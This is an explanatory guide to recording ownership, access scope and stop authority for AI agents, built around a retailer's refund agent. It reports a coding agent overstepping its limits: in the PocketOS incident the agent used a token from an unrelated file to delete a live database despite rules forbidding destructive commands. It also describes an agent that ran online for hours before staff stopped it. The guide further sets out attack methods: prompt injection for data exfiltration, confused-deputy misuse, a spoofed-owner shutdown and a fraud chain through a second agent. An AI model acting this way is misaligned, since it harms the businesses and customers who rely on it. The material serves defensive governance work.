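IF4IT's *Ownership and Stakeholder attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* separates the business owner from the technical owner. It also adds an "accountable individual", one person who answers to regulators and auditors for the agent's conduct. It requires one for agents that deal with outsiders or have more autonomy, and in many companies this will be the business owner. None of the attributes records the deployer. Singla's draft defines the deployer as the party that sets up an agent on behalf of a "principal", the person or organisation on whose authority the agent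 acts. The deployer and principal can be the same, but someone who set up an agent at a manager's request is often the wrong person to ask whether the company still wants it.

Product labels make these roles easy to confuse. Microsoft's guide to the roles in Entra, its system for managing logins, defines an "owner" as a technical administrator and a "sponsor" as the person answerable for the agent's purpose. A "manager" can request access for an agent's user account but can't change or delete the agent. If the retailer copied Entra's owners into its business owner field, the field would list technical administrators. Vault's "owner" can be a person or a team. In a sample record from HashiCorp it is "platform-team", so the employee on call would have no named person to ring.

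Companies with many agents will be tempted to fill these fields automatically. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 product since May, and it named the question of who owns each one as a challenge at that scale. But the values that systems supply can be misleading:

- Entra requires a sponsor for every new agent identity. If a person creates one through an application and names no sponsor, Entra generally assigns that person, who may have no say over the agent's purpose.
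- Microsoft's registry requires either an owner or a managing application, so a valid record may name no human at all.
- For agents built in Microsoft's Foundry, SailPoint's *Microsoft Foundry Agent* warns that "createdBy" identifies whoever created the surrounding project, who may have had nothing to do with the agent.

Imported names are useful as suggestions, but each person should confirm their role before it is marked as settled in the register. This takes one message and can reveal that the supposed business owner has never heard of the agent.

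Entra's sponsor comes closest to a stop authority, because sponsors can disable an agent. Microsoft's guide contradicts itself about whether they can turn it back on. One passage lists enabling agents among their powers, but another says that owners can re-enable a disabled agent and sponsors can't. A company that relies on sponsors should test this before an incident. It should also check who the sponsors are, because a group can be a sponsor, and then every member can disable the agent, even if the company didn't intend that.

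### What the published lists have in common

IF4IT's list is a set of suggestions for a company's own register. The other three records in this table belong to working software. Microsoft documents both of its records as beta versions and may still change them.

| Field | IF4IT list | HashiCorp Vault record | Microsoft agent identity | Microsoft registry record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Yes, never reused | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus the original platform's ID |
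| Display name | Yes | Required | Yes | Required |
| Purpose | Yes | Optional | No | Optional |
| Agent version | Yes, at a later stage | No | No | Optional, in a free-form "agent card" |
| Model | Yes | No | No | No field of its own |
| Status | Yes | No | Enabled or disabled | No |
| Vendor | Model provider, platform provider and builder | No | No | Original platform; provider optional, in the agent card |
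| Creator | Builder | No | Application that created it | User or application |
| Responsible people | Business owner, technical owner and accountable individual | One owner, optional | Sponsor required, owners optional | Owners or a managing application |
| Named stop authority | Yes | No | No | No |

All four have an identifier, a name and a place to record a responsible party, but they share little else. IF4IT marks the identifier, name and description as mandatory, but says in its overview that every attribute is optional. A company therefore has to decide for itself which fields may stay empty.

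Only IF4IT's *Operational attributes for the AI Agents Inventory* has a field for the person authorized to stop the agent. It pairs this with a kill switch field, which records whether and how someone can halt the agent immediately, so that the named person has both the authority to stop the agent and a working way to do it.

The three software records were never meant to hold a company's decisions about authority, so it would be unfair to call the missing field a defect. Some of the surrounding products can stop an agent. Entra can disable its identity, and Microsoft lets AI administrators block agents from the Agent 365 registry. For Vault's registry, HashiCorp's *Agent registration endpoints* describes operations to create, read, update, delete and list records, but none to suspend an agent.

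### How long the list should be

IF4IT's descriptive, ownership, lifecycle, technical, operational and vendor groups contain 36 attributes. A company with 300 agents would have to fill in 10,800 values before it got to security, risk or compliance. People faced with a form that long tend to guess or leave fields blank, and guesses are worse than blanks because readers can mistake them for real answers.

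There is still a good argument for a long list. An auditor looking into an old refund may ask which instructions the agent was following and which model it used that day, and nobody can reconstruct those details if the company didn't keep them. An agent that pays out money also deserves more documentation than one that books meeting rooms.

IF4IT offers two ways to ease the conflict. It tags each attribute "Crawl", "Walk" or "Run" by how early a company should adopt it, and 15 of the 36 are "Crawl". It also marks whether a person must enter the value or a system can supply it, and advises against typing in data a system already holds. In its overview, IF4IT adds that a spreadsheet with the "Crawl" fields filled in is worth more than a sophisticated tool with no data.

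That advice is sound, but much of what auditors need is history, which more fields won't provide. A register that keeps every old value with its date can show who was responsible for an agent on any given day. The entry can link to full instructions, test results and contracts in the systems that already hold them. The minimum then includes only fields that someone would need during an incident or whose information the company would otherwise lose.

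Fourteen fields pass that test. They expand the six core fields and add the autonomy setting. For the refund agent, the retailer can now complete eleven of them:

| Field | Refund agent | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | AG-0147, plus the platform's own ID | Register and platform |
| Name | Refund Agent, also known as Returns Bot | Platform and staff |
| Purpose and users | Pays refunds to customers who have returned goods; customer service staff send it cases | Business owner |
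| Status | Active | Technical maintainer |
| Agent version | Version 7, changed on 20 November | Platform |
| Model and version | The model company's model; version unknown, asked the platform vendor on 3 December | Platform vendor |
| Vendors | Platform vendor and model company, with the details for each layer | Contracts |
| Deployer | The analyst who set it up, now in another team | Deployer confirms |
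| Business owner | Head of customer service | Business owner confirms |
| Technical maintainer | The engineer who looks after it | Maintainer confirms |
| Autonomy setting | Pays without a person's approval | Platform |
| Access scope | Blank | – |
| Stop authority | Blank | – |
| Decision velocity | Blank | – |

The real entry would give each person's name and phone number, and a deputy for when that person is away. The model's version is marked "unknown" with a date, which is more useful than a blank because the next reader can see that somebody has asked and can follow up with the vendor.

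## Recording what the agent can reach

Access scope is the first of the three blanks in the refund agent's entry. On Saturday evening, the employee on call can see the false refunds but can't tell whether the agent could also be changing orders or emailing customers. To fill in the field, the retailer has to find out how the agent accesses each system and what it can do there.

### How an agent gets in

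Software gets into a system with a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that proves the software has permission). An agent may run with a user's permissions, have its own account, or share a key with other programs. The choice affects what investigators can trace afterwards and what else stops working when the company cuts off the agent's access.

The crudest way for an agent to borrow a user's permissions is to log in as the user, but then the logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the agent has the user's password, the company may also have to lock the user out to stop the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that acted. The company can then withdraw the token while the user keeps working.

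Even with such a token, the agent's reach changes with each user. It has a clerk's access when it works for a clerk and the finance director's when it works for the director. HashiCorp's Vault limits this reach with an "authorization ceiling", allowing a request only if the user's permissions and the agent's ceiling both permit it. The ceiling is therefore useful to record in the register, since it is the most the agent can do for any user, but it doesn't limit what the agent does when acting as itself.

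An agent with its own account is easier to trace and cut off, because the log shows which agent acted and an administrator can disable that one account. But the log may not show who asked for the action. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn about agents that serve several people with no record of whom each task was for.

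An agent's own account also tends to have enough access for every task it might do, so someone with little access can use the agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee outside the IT group tells it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its account can delete logs.

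A shared key is the worst of these arrangements because the log shows the key but not which program used it, and revoking the key stops every program that depends on it. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among agents or never change.

The refund agent has its own account for order records and email, but it pays refunds with a key that the retailer's online returns page also uses. Revoking that key would take down that page too. For each system, the entry should therefore record the credential the agent uses, where staff can revoke it, and what else would stop working if they did.

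### A token with more power than its task

On Friday 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test area separate from the live service, when it encountered a credential that didn't match.

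The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage volumes. Railway's system deleted the volume containing the live database in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

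Crane wrote that the backups were in the same volume and that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

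Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that Railway had recovered all the customer's data and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science, which covered the case in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this, so "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's had the widest access possible, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation does describe narrower tokens, some limited to one workspace and others to one environment of one project.

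Crane still has a point, because those tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A staging token would have kept the agent out of production. But PocketOS needed to manage its services' domains, and a production token might still have been able to delete the database. Other companies limit keys by operation. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions* (2026), a July product update, describes keys that can read conversations but can't delete users.

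When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote that explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Both companies agree on what the token could do, so that is not in doubt.

PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but nothing in Railway's system enforced those rules. A register should therefore record the limits that systems enforce, not the limits in an agent's instructions. An entry for this agent might also have listed only the staging environment, since nobody had knowingly given it the token. An agent's access scope includes every working credential in the files it can read, so somebody has to search those files for credentials.

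### What to record for each system

The entry needs a line for each system the agent can reach. Each line should specify the environment, because "order database" could mean the live database or a test copy.

The data sensitivity field can use the company's existing classes, such as public, internal and personal. It should show the class of the most sensitive data the agent can open, even if the agent has instructions to avoid that data or keep it private. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

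It is better to list what the agent can create, change, delete or pay than to record only "read" or "write" access, because adding a note to a customer's record and deleting that record are both writing. In *What is an agent inventory?*, a page from the agent-control company Speakeasy, Sullivan similarly distinguishes read-only tools from destructive ones such as "create_refund". The entry also needs a special warning if the agent can edit logs or change its own permissions. Editing logs would let it erase the evidence of what it did, and changing its permissions could make the rest of the entry wrong.

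The spending limit needs two numbers, one for a single payment and one for the total over a period. The total is harder to enforce when several copies of an agent run at once. Suppose $300 remains and two copies each check the balance before paying $200. Both see enough money and pay, and the total goes $100 over the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the amount against both limits before it issues a single-use credential. The second copy would find $100 left and get no credential.

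Outside communication covers anyone outside the company the agent can send information to. Sullivan relays a warning from the security researcher Simon Willison about agents that can see private data, read content from untrusted sources and communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in that content (prompt injection) and get the agent to send out the private data. The refund agent has all three abilities, because it reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes back. The agent is much less useful to an attacker if it can write only to the address on the order it is handling.

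The last sub-field records whether someone can undo each action, which may depend on how the agent performs it. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its dashboard, the web page where people manage their services. Deletions through its API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. An entry reading "deletion: recoverable for 48 hours" would therefore have been wrong for an agent that deleted through the API.

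Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now covered the API too. Vendors can change these rules, so the answer needs a date, the time limit, and the person or company that can reverse the action. "The vendor may be able to help" should count as "no". PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without it.

### Access granted, used and needed

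An agent's credentials show the access a company has granted, and its logs show the access it has used, but neither shows what the agent needs for its purpose. An agent whose logs show no misuse may still be able to do a great deal of damage. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend examining both an agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

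The refund agent's instructions tell it to pass any refund above $200 to the customer service staff. It has always done so, but the payment key would let it refund the full price of any order, and the retailer's most expensive product costs $2,000. A comparison of the three kinds of access makes such gaps visible:

| Action | Granted | Used in the past 90 days | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Up to $2,000 | Up to $180 | Up to $200 |
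| Change a delivery address | Yes | Never | No |
| Open a recent order | Yes | Daily | Yes |
| Open an archived order | Yes | Never | Yes, when a customer disputes an old refund |

The retailer can remove the permissions the agent doesn't need, which here are refunds above $200 and address changes. It shouldn't remove every unused permission, as the archived orders show. The retailer can use logs to find permissions to question, but the business owner has to say which ones the work requires.

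Sometimes even the owner can't say in advance what an agent will reach, because the agent chooses its own way to a goal. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can prepare a report by processing company records locally or by sending them to an outside service. Only the second option requires permission to disclose the records to another company. By refusing that permission, the company can ensure that the assistant processes them locally.

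A company that isn't sure what an agent needs to reach can start with narrow access and add more when the agent is refused something it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this gradual approach. It causes some delay, and staff have to handle the refused requests, but starting with broad access relies on someone remembering to reduce it later.

### Reach through tools and other agents

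An agent with few permissions can still do a lot if it can call something that has many. For example, a tool named "search orders" may log in to the database with an account that can also delete orders. If the tool passes on whatever command the agent writes, the agent can delete orders even though its own account can't.

Other agents extend an agent's reach in the same way. The retailer also has an accounts agent, AG-0092, which updates customers' details, including the bank account that receives their refunds. The refund agent can't change those details, but it can send requests to AG-0092. A fraudster could exploit the connection as follows:

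1. The fraudster emails the refund agent in a customer's name, asking for a refund to a new bank account.
2. The refund agent passes the change of account to AG-0092.
3. AG-0092 accepts requests from the retailer's other agents, so it saves the new account.
4. The refund agent sends the money there.

This is the confused deputy problem again, with one agent in place of the employee. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so neither log would show a violation. A reader of the refund agent's entry would also miss the danger if the entry listed only that agent's permissions.

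To find an agent's indirect reach, staff can list every tool and agent it can call and look up what each one can do with its own credentials. They then repeat this for whatever those tools and agents can call, until they find nothing new. They can leave out an action only if the system that performs it checks that the original requester has permission. If an agent can create other agents, its reach includes any access it can give them.

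The refund agent's entry should therefore include a line such as "Through AG-0092: can change the bank account that receives a refund". It should link to AG-0092's entry instead of copying its permissions, because a copy would go out of date when AG-0092 gained a new permission. AG-0092's entry should also link back to the refund agent's. Sullivan similarly recommends linking the records of agents and tools, because staff have to find every agent that uses a tool if an attacker takes it over.

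Links back also show what can reach a sensitive agent. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer support agent. The organisation had given the component broad access without a proper review and had separated its agents poorly, so the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Someone who checked only what the refund agent can call would miss this route, because the attack comes through something that can call it.

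Reid and colleagues recommend that each handover in these chains pass on only the permissions needed for that task, and that every sensitive action trigger a fresh check of whether the person behind the request has authorised it. If AG-0092 saved a new bank account only after the customer had logged in to confirm it, the fraudster's email would fail.

### Narrowing the refund agent's access

Filling in the field has given the retailer several reasons to change the agent's access before recording it. It gives the agent its own payment key and has the payment system refuse any refund above $200. It removes the permission to change addresses, limits outgoing email to the address on the order, and adds the customer's confirmation to AG-0092. The completed field looks like this:

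| System | Credential | Most sensitive data | What the agent can do | Limit | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order records, live | Agent's own account | Names, addresses, purchases | Read | Recent and archived orders | Nothing to undo |
| Payment system, live | Agent's own key | Payment history | Pay refunds | $200 for one refund; no limit on the total | No; the retailer can only ask the customer to return the money |
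| Customer service email | Agent's own account | Customers' messages | Read and send | Only to the address on the order | No |
| AG-0092, accounts agent | Agent's own account | Customers' bank details | Request changes | Customer must confirm a new bank account | Yes, but not refunds already paid |

These changes reduce the possible loss even if nobody is watching. Before, five false refunds of $2,000 each would have reached the $10,000 loss that the retailer will accept from one fault. With the new limit, it would take at least 50. At the agent's top speed of 120 refunds a minute, the most it could pay out in one minute falls from $240,000 to $24,000.

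That is still a lot of money for an agent to control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying refunds without approval does not really fit that description. A retailer that still lets an agent do this has more reason to keep its access narrow.

The $200 limit also doesn't stop false refunds of ordinary size. On Saturday the agent is paying about $40 at a time, so it still takes 250 refunds to reach $10,000. Limiting total refunds to $10,000 an hour would block almost two thirds of the agent's normal payouts, which come to $28,800 an hour (12 refunds a minute × 60 minutes × $40).

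The most useful restriction would be for the payment system to release a refund only after the warehouse had recorded the returned goods. Unlike a limit on the amount, this would stop the agent from paying customers who had returned nothing. The retailer's warehouse and payment systems aren't connected, though, so the agent can still make those payments.

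## Naming the person who can stop the agent

The refund agent can still make false payments, so the retailer needs somebody who can stop it. The stop authority field in the agent's entry is blank, and there is a good argument for filling it before the company finishes searching for agents or narrowing their access. The field takes little time to fill, it is often blank, and while it is blank an alert may reach nobody with the right to act. All three claims need some qualification.

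### The argument for closing this gap first

Typing a name takes seconds, but the business owner also has to give that person the authority to stop the agent, and the person has to accept it. If that takes 20 minutes per agent, a company with 300 agents needs 100 hours of conversation, or fewer if one person covers several similar agents. Narrowing the refund agent's access took longer because it required changes to the payment system and another agent.

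A company can usually take less than a day to name someone who can stop the agent during office hours, but it may need weeks to arrange cover for nights and weekends. An employee who works 40 hours a week is there for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, and covering the rest requires a rota and perhaps extra pay.

Even with perfect monitoring, an alert may reach an employee who has a login that could pause the agent but doesn't know whether the company allows it. Some people would pause it anyway, and they might save the company a lot of money. When the register field is empty, a stop is still possible, but it depends on who happens to be working and how bold they are. In the worst case, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of crisis-management technology, uses the term "active responsibility gap" for this situation,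 taken from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

An agent can keep running long after a person sees an alert about it. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about one of its own agents within 15 minutes, a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Naming the person who can stop an agent removes the delay caused by not knowing who may decide, but not delays with other causes, such as a control that fails or a reader who doubts that the problem is serious.

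### What the ISACA poll measured

Nobody seems to have counted the blank stop authority fields in companies' registers. The nearest evidence comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, which polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. The table gives ISACA's wording in quotation marks:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| "how quickly they could halt an AI system due to a security incident" | Don't know, 56%; within 60 minutes, 32%; more than 60 minutes, 7% |
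| "documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems if something goes wrong" | Have one and test it regularly, 12%; don't know whether they have one, 39% |
| Who is "ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error" | Board or executives, 28%; don't know, 20%; chief information or technology officer, 18%; chief information security officer, 13% |
| How people oversee the actions AI takes | Approve most of them beforehand, 36%; review some afterwards, 26%; don't know, 20%; step in only when alerted, 11% |

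The answers don't add up to 100% because ISACA did not announce all of them.

The 56% figure measures what individuals know, so it doesn't show what their employers can do. An auditor may not know how quickly the company could halt an AI system, even if an engineer there could do it in a minute. Still, these respondents work in auditing, security and governance, so they should know more about it than most of their colleagues. An on-call employee who has never heard of the agent is unlikely to know more than they do.

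The 32% figure is less reliable than it looks. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) describes these respondents as people who "believe" they could halt a system within the hour, and the poll didn't time anyone. An hour is also far too long for the refund agent, which pays out $28,800 in that time at its normal rate.

ISACA asked about AI systems in general, and a chatbot that only answers questions is easier to switch off than an agent in the middle of a batch of payments. The association also sells courses and credentials in AI auditing and AI security, so it benefits if companies think they are unprepared. The poll is also somewhat old, since ISACA questioned its European respondents between 6 and 22 February and many companies have added agents since then. The results from those 681 Europeans were much the same. SecurityBrief UK's *European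 firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% didn't know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system, and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour.

The answers about responsibility are of limited use for a register, because a company could settle who is responsible for harm and still have nobody who can prevent it. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* reports that half of respondents in Oceania held boards and executives ultimately accountable, against 28% worldwide. That may be the right answer to ISACA's question, but a director who is ultimately responsible for the refund agent probably has no login for it and isn't watching it on a Saturday evening.

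The 12% figure for documented and regularly tested processes is the strongest sign of a gap, because staff could hardly test a process that didn't specify who carries it out. The poll makes it likely that many stop authority fields are empty, but it doesn't show how many, because ISACA did not ask whether organisations had named a person for each system. A company can check its own fields in a few minutes by sorting its register on that column.

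### What the person needs

Naming someone can be as useless as leaving the field blank if that person can't stop the agent. They need permission to stop it, a working control, colleagues who can take over, some understanding of the agent's job, and protection if the stop turns out to be a mistake.

Permission to stop an agent should be in writing and come from someone who already has the right to suspend the work, usually the business owner. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after a company's controls are in place. A title such as "Security Owner" qualifies only if the role carries that authority. One way to check is to ask the named person whether they could stop the agent now without calling anyone. Someone who would let their manager know first doesn't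 have stop authority.

Stopping and restarting should be separate rights. Restarting the agent means accepting whatever risk remains, so the retailer can reserve that decision for the business owner. It can then give out the right to stop more freely, because a mistaken stop lasts only until the business owner reviews it. Pausing the refund agent unnecessarily for an hour delays about 720 refunds, which staff can pay later, while false refunds are much harder to put right. Some agents are riskier to pause. If an agent is moving customer records from one system to another, stopping it halfway could leave some records in neither, and the named person has to know that before they need to stop it.

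Next, the person needs a login that can pause the agent, on a device they carry, with the steps written down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of halting AI agents, points out that if engineers can't build a reliable stop, the law can't create one by declaring that it exists. A register can't do so either. If a company splits the job between a manager who decides and an engineer who pauses the agent, it must reach both of them. If each answers nine urgent calls in ten, the company reaches both only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

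Deputies improve those odds. If either of two people can decide and act alone, and each answers nine calls in ten, the chance that neither answers is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). This assumes that their absences are independent, which is unlikely on New Year's Eve or during a team event. Deputies should therefore come from different teams where possible. They also need the same authority as the first person, because having to prove that the first person is unreachable would delay stopping the agent.

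A duty role can replace a fixed name, as long as a rota assigns one named person to it at every hour. An employee reading the entry needs the name and phone number of the person on duty at that moment. The rota also has to account for how much one person can watch. Elsayed and Jones found that organisations struggle in practice to oversee every agent and its decisions. A fault in a shared model could set off alerts from a dozen agents at once. If one person is the only stop authority on 60 entries, somebody should ask how that person would handle such a fault.

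The person doesn't have to understand how the model works or follow each refund, but does have to recognise when the agent is failing at its purpose. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* makes a similar distinction for drones, where meaningful human control covers the mission's purpose and the limits of the operation but not each drone's every movement. For the refund agent, the person can check the five latest refunds against the warehouse's records of returned goods. If two or more have no return, the person stops the agent. The person also stops it if the records are unavailable or confusing, because a pause does little harm.

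Rules like that also support the person making the decision. Without them, the employee on call has to weigh visible problems, such as a queue of annoyed customers and a manager asking why refunds have stopped, against a loss that may not be happening. Most people in that position will wait for more information. So the authority to stop the agent should come with a written promise that the company won't discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, even if it was unnecessary. That promise will have little effect if the person's bonus depends on how quickly customers get their refunds.

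After a mistaken stop, the review should look at the test that prompted it. Perhaps the warehouse's records were a day behind, and five refunds were too few to check. If the first person to stop an agent wrongly is criticised for it, colleagues will hear about it, and the next person will hesitate.

### Why a team, a committee or a vendor won't do

"The IT team" is probably the most natural entry, but it doesn't identify one person who must answer the phone. When an alert goes to eight people, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. The team may also lack permission to stop the agent, even if its members can disable any account in the company, because nobody has told them that they may suspend customers' refunds. A team becomes a usable answer once it has a duty engineer, a rota and written permission, and the entry can then give the engineer's name.

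A committee may have the authority to stop an agent, but it can't meet in time. The advisory firm Trusted Agents, in *The Agentic Shift* (2026), tells people accountable for governance that their "circuit breaker" is not a committee, and suggests they ask what the escalation path is at 2am. The firm sells help with this problem, but the question is fair. Committees are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as what should trigger a stop or whether an agent that has failed twice should run again.

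Vendors can act quickly, and some can cut off an agent completely. But the refund agent's platform vendor can't tell a false refund from a real one, because the evidence is in the retailer's warehouse. The vendor may also want the retailer's instruction before interrupting its business. The retailer remains responsible either way. Elsayed and Jones report that regulators want responsibility to rest with the organisation that puts an agent into use, not the company that supplies the model. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) extends this to vendors' systems and consultants' work, arguing that an organisation should be able to trace everything it produces to a person who answers for it.

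The vendor can still stop the agent if the retailer's own control fails. It needs a list of the people whose instructions it will accept, and that list should match the names in the register. Otherwise, the vendor may refuse a stop request from the deputy and ask for the account holder instead.

The field can't name a piece of software either. A monitoring program may pause the agent by itself, often faster than any person could, but somebody must decide beforehand when it should do so and answer for the result. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* likewise lets an agent carry out work within the authority that people give it, but reserves the decision to accept the remaining risk for a person or a legal body.

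### Finding agents and narrowing access

A company should name a stop authority for each agent as it finds it, rather than wait for the search to finish, because searches have no clear end. In the earlier example, the company had found 75 agents and could say only that there were probably at least 90. Leaving all 75 without a stop authority while it looked for the rest would not make anyone safer.

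A company with no list of its agents has to start by looking for them, perhaps for a day or two, in the places where they are easiest to find. After that, it can keep looking while it names the person who can stop each agent as the agent enters the register. The company can also choose one person, such as the security team's duty officer, as the stop authority for any agent that has no entry. That covers at least some of the missing agents. The duty officer won't know what an unregistered agent is for and may stop a useful one, but its user will then come forward and the company can register it.

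The case for narrowing access first is harder to answer, because limits work when nobody is watching and don't depend on a phone call. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for anyone on call to stop, but a token with fewer permissions would have prevented it. When an agent can do something quick and irreversible, limiting its access protects the company more than naming someone who can stop it.

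But narrowing an agent's permissions takes longer, and it leaves gaps, as it did with the refund agent. Somebody has to deal with whatever the limits let through, and with anything that goes wrong in the weeks before they are in place. Naming that person should come first mainly because it takes little effort and barely delays the other work. An engineer who can remove a plainly unnecessary permission in ten minutes shouldn't wait for the register.

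### Letting any employee stop an agent

Some companies might prefer to let any employee stop an agent instead of naming one person. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem quickly. Similarly, customer service staff may hear about false refunds before any monitoring system detects them, and they could stop the agent without first finding the right colleague.

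People who want to cause trouble can use an open stop too. *The Law of Stop* describes how a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, then instructed the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, which it did. Someone with a grudge against the retailer could halt its refunds in the same way during the January sales. A factory worker has to be in the factory to pull a cord. A company that lets every employee stop an agent needs another way to confirm that the person giving the order is an employee, so it should accept the order only through a control that checks their login.

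Even when the login check works, a more basic problem is that allowing every employee to stop the refund agent doesn't make anyone responsible for stopping it. If it needs to be stopped at three in the morning, no one is required to be awake to do it. And if every employee can also restart the agent, two people who disagree could repeatedly undo each other's decisions.

The retailer can get most of the benefit by letting any customer service employee pause the refund agent for 15 minutes. Pausing it triggers an automatic call to the person with stop authority, who extends or lifts the pause. At worst, a mistaken pause delays about 180 refunds. This works because refunds can wait 15 minutes, but it would be a bad idea for an agent whose interruption could do damage.

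### The danger of a scapegoat

The most serious objection comes from studies of accidents. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest to a complicated system takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it.

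*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI failures with older disasters. It finds that in accounts of the Uber self-driving car crash, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the explosion at Chernobyl, the operators took blame that belonged at least partly to the larger system around them. The paper predicts the same for AI. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't have, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot's advice.

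A stop authority field could easily create another crumple zone. The retailer chose an agent that pays without approval, left its warehouse and payment systems unconnected, and entered one employee's name in the field. When the money is gone, the managers can blame that employee. An accurate register makes this easier because any investigator can find the name there.

Leaving the field blank wouldn't protect anybody, though, because managers would then blame whoever happened to be on call, who would have had even less power to act. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* distinguishes an accountable person, who has reason to fear punishment but also has real discretion over what happens, from a scapegoat, who has only the fear. The refund agent's named person gets that discretion from authority to act without prior approval, a working control and protection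 for honest mistakes. A company that supplies only the name puts that person in the moral crumple zone Elish described.

Responsibility also has to stay with the other people in the entry. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* proposes distributed responsibility as an alternative to putting it all on one operator. Several people share responsibility across a system's life, and each can trace and act on their own part. The business owner answers for letting the refund agent pay without approval, the technical maintainer for its settings, and the retailer's management for accepting a loss of up to $10,000. The person with stop authority answers only for responding sensibly to an alert that reached them. The entry should state this in a sentence, so that an investigator who finds the person's name also sees the limits of their responsibility.

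People should also be able to refuse the role. If the engineer says "I can't accept this, because I have no login at weekends", the retailer learns about a fault in its arrangements without an incident. None of these protections help if the agent can do unacceptable damage before anyone could respond. In that case, the named person will take the blame for something they could not have prevented, and the company needs a different control.

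### The refund agent's entry

The head of customer service can suspend refunds but doesn't know the agent's settings, and the engineer who does know them sleeps at night.

On Saturday evening, the employee on call saw the false refunds but had to find someone else to act. The retailer's best choice outside office hours is therefore to give that employee the authority and the means to stop the agent without phoning anyone first. The employee on call changes from shift to shift and may know little about refunds, so everyone on the rota needs a short lesson on the five-refund test and a login that lets them pause the agent but not change it.

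| Part of the field | Refund agent, AG-0147 |
|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, 9am to 6pm | The engineer who maintains the agent |
| Evenings, nights, weekends and public holidays | The employee on call, whose name and number are on the rota |
| Deputies, in order | Customer service shift manager, in office hours; the engineer, at other times; then the head of customer service |
| When to ring the next person | After two minutes without an answer |
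| What they may do | Pause the agent without asking anyone, and instruct the platform vendor to halt it |
| When they should do it | Two of the last five refunds have no returned goods, or nobody can tell |
| Who else can pause it | Any customer service employee, for 15 minutes |
| Who may restart it | The head of customer service, after the engineer has found the cause |
| What happens to refunds | Customer service staff pay urgent ones by hand; the rest wait |
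| Protection | No discipline for a stop made in good faith; the head of customer service has signed this |
| What they answer for | Responding to alerts that reach them, not the agent's design or settings |
| Accepted | By the engineer, the deputies and everyone on the rota, on 4 December |

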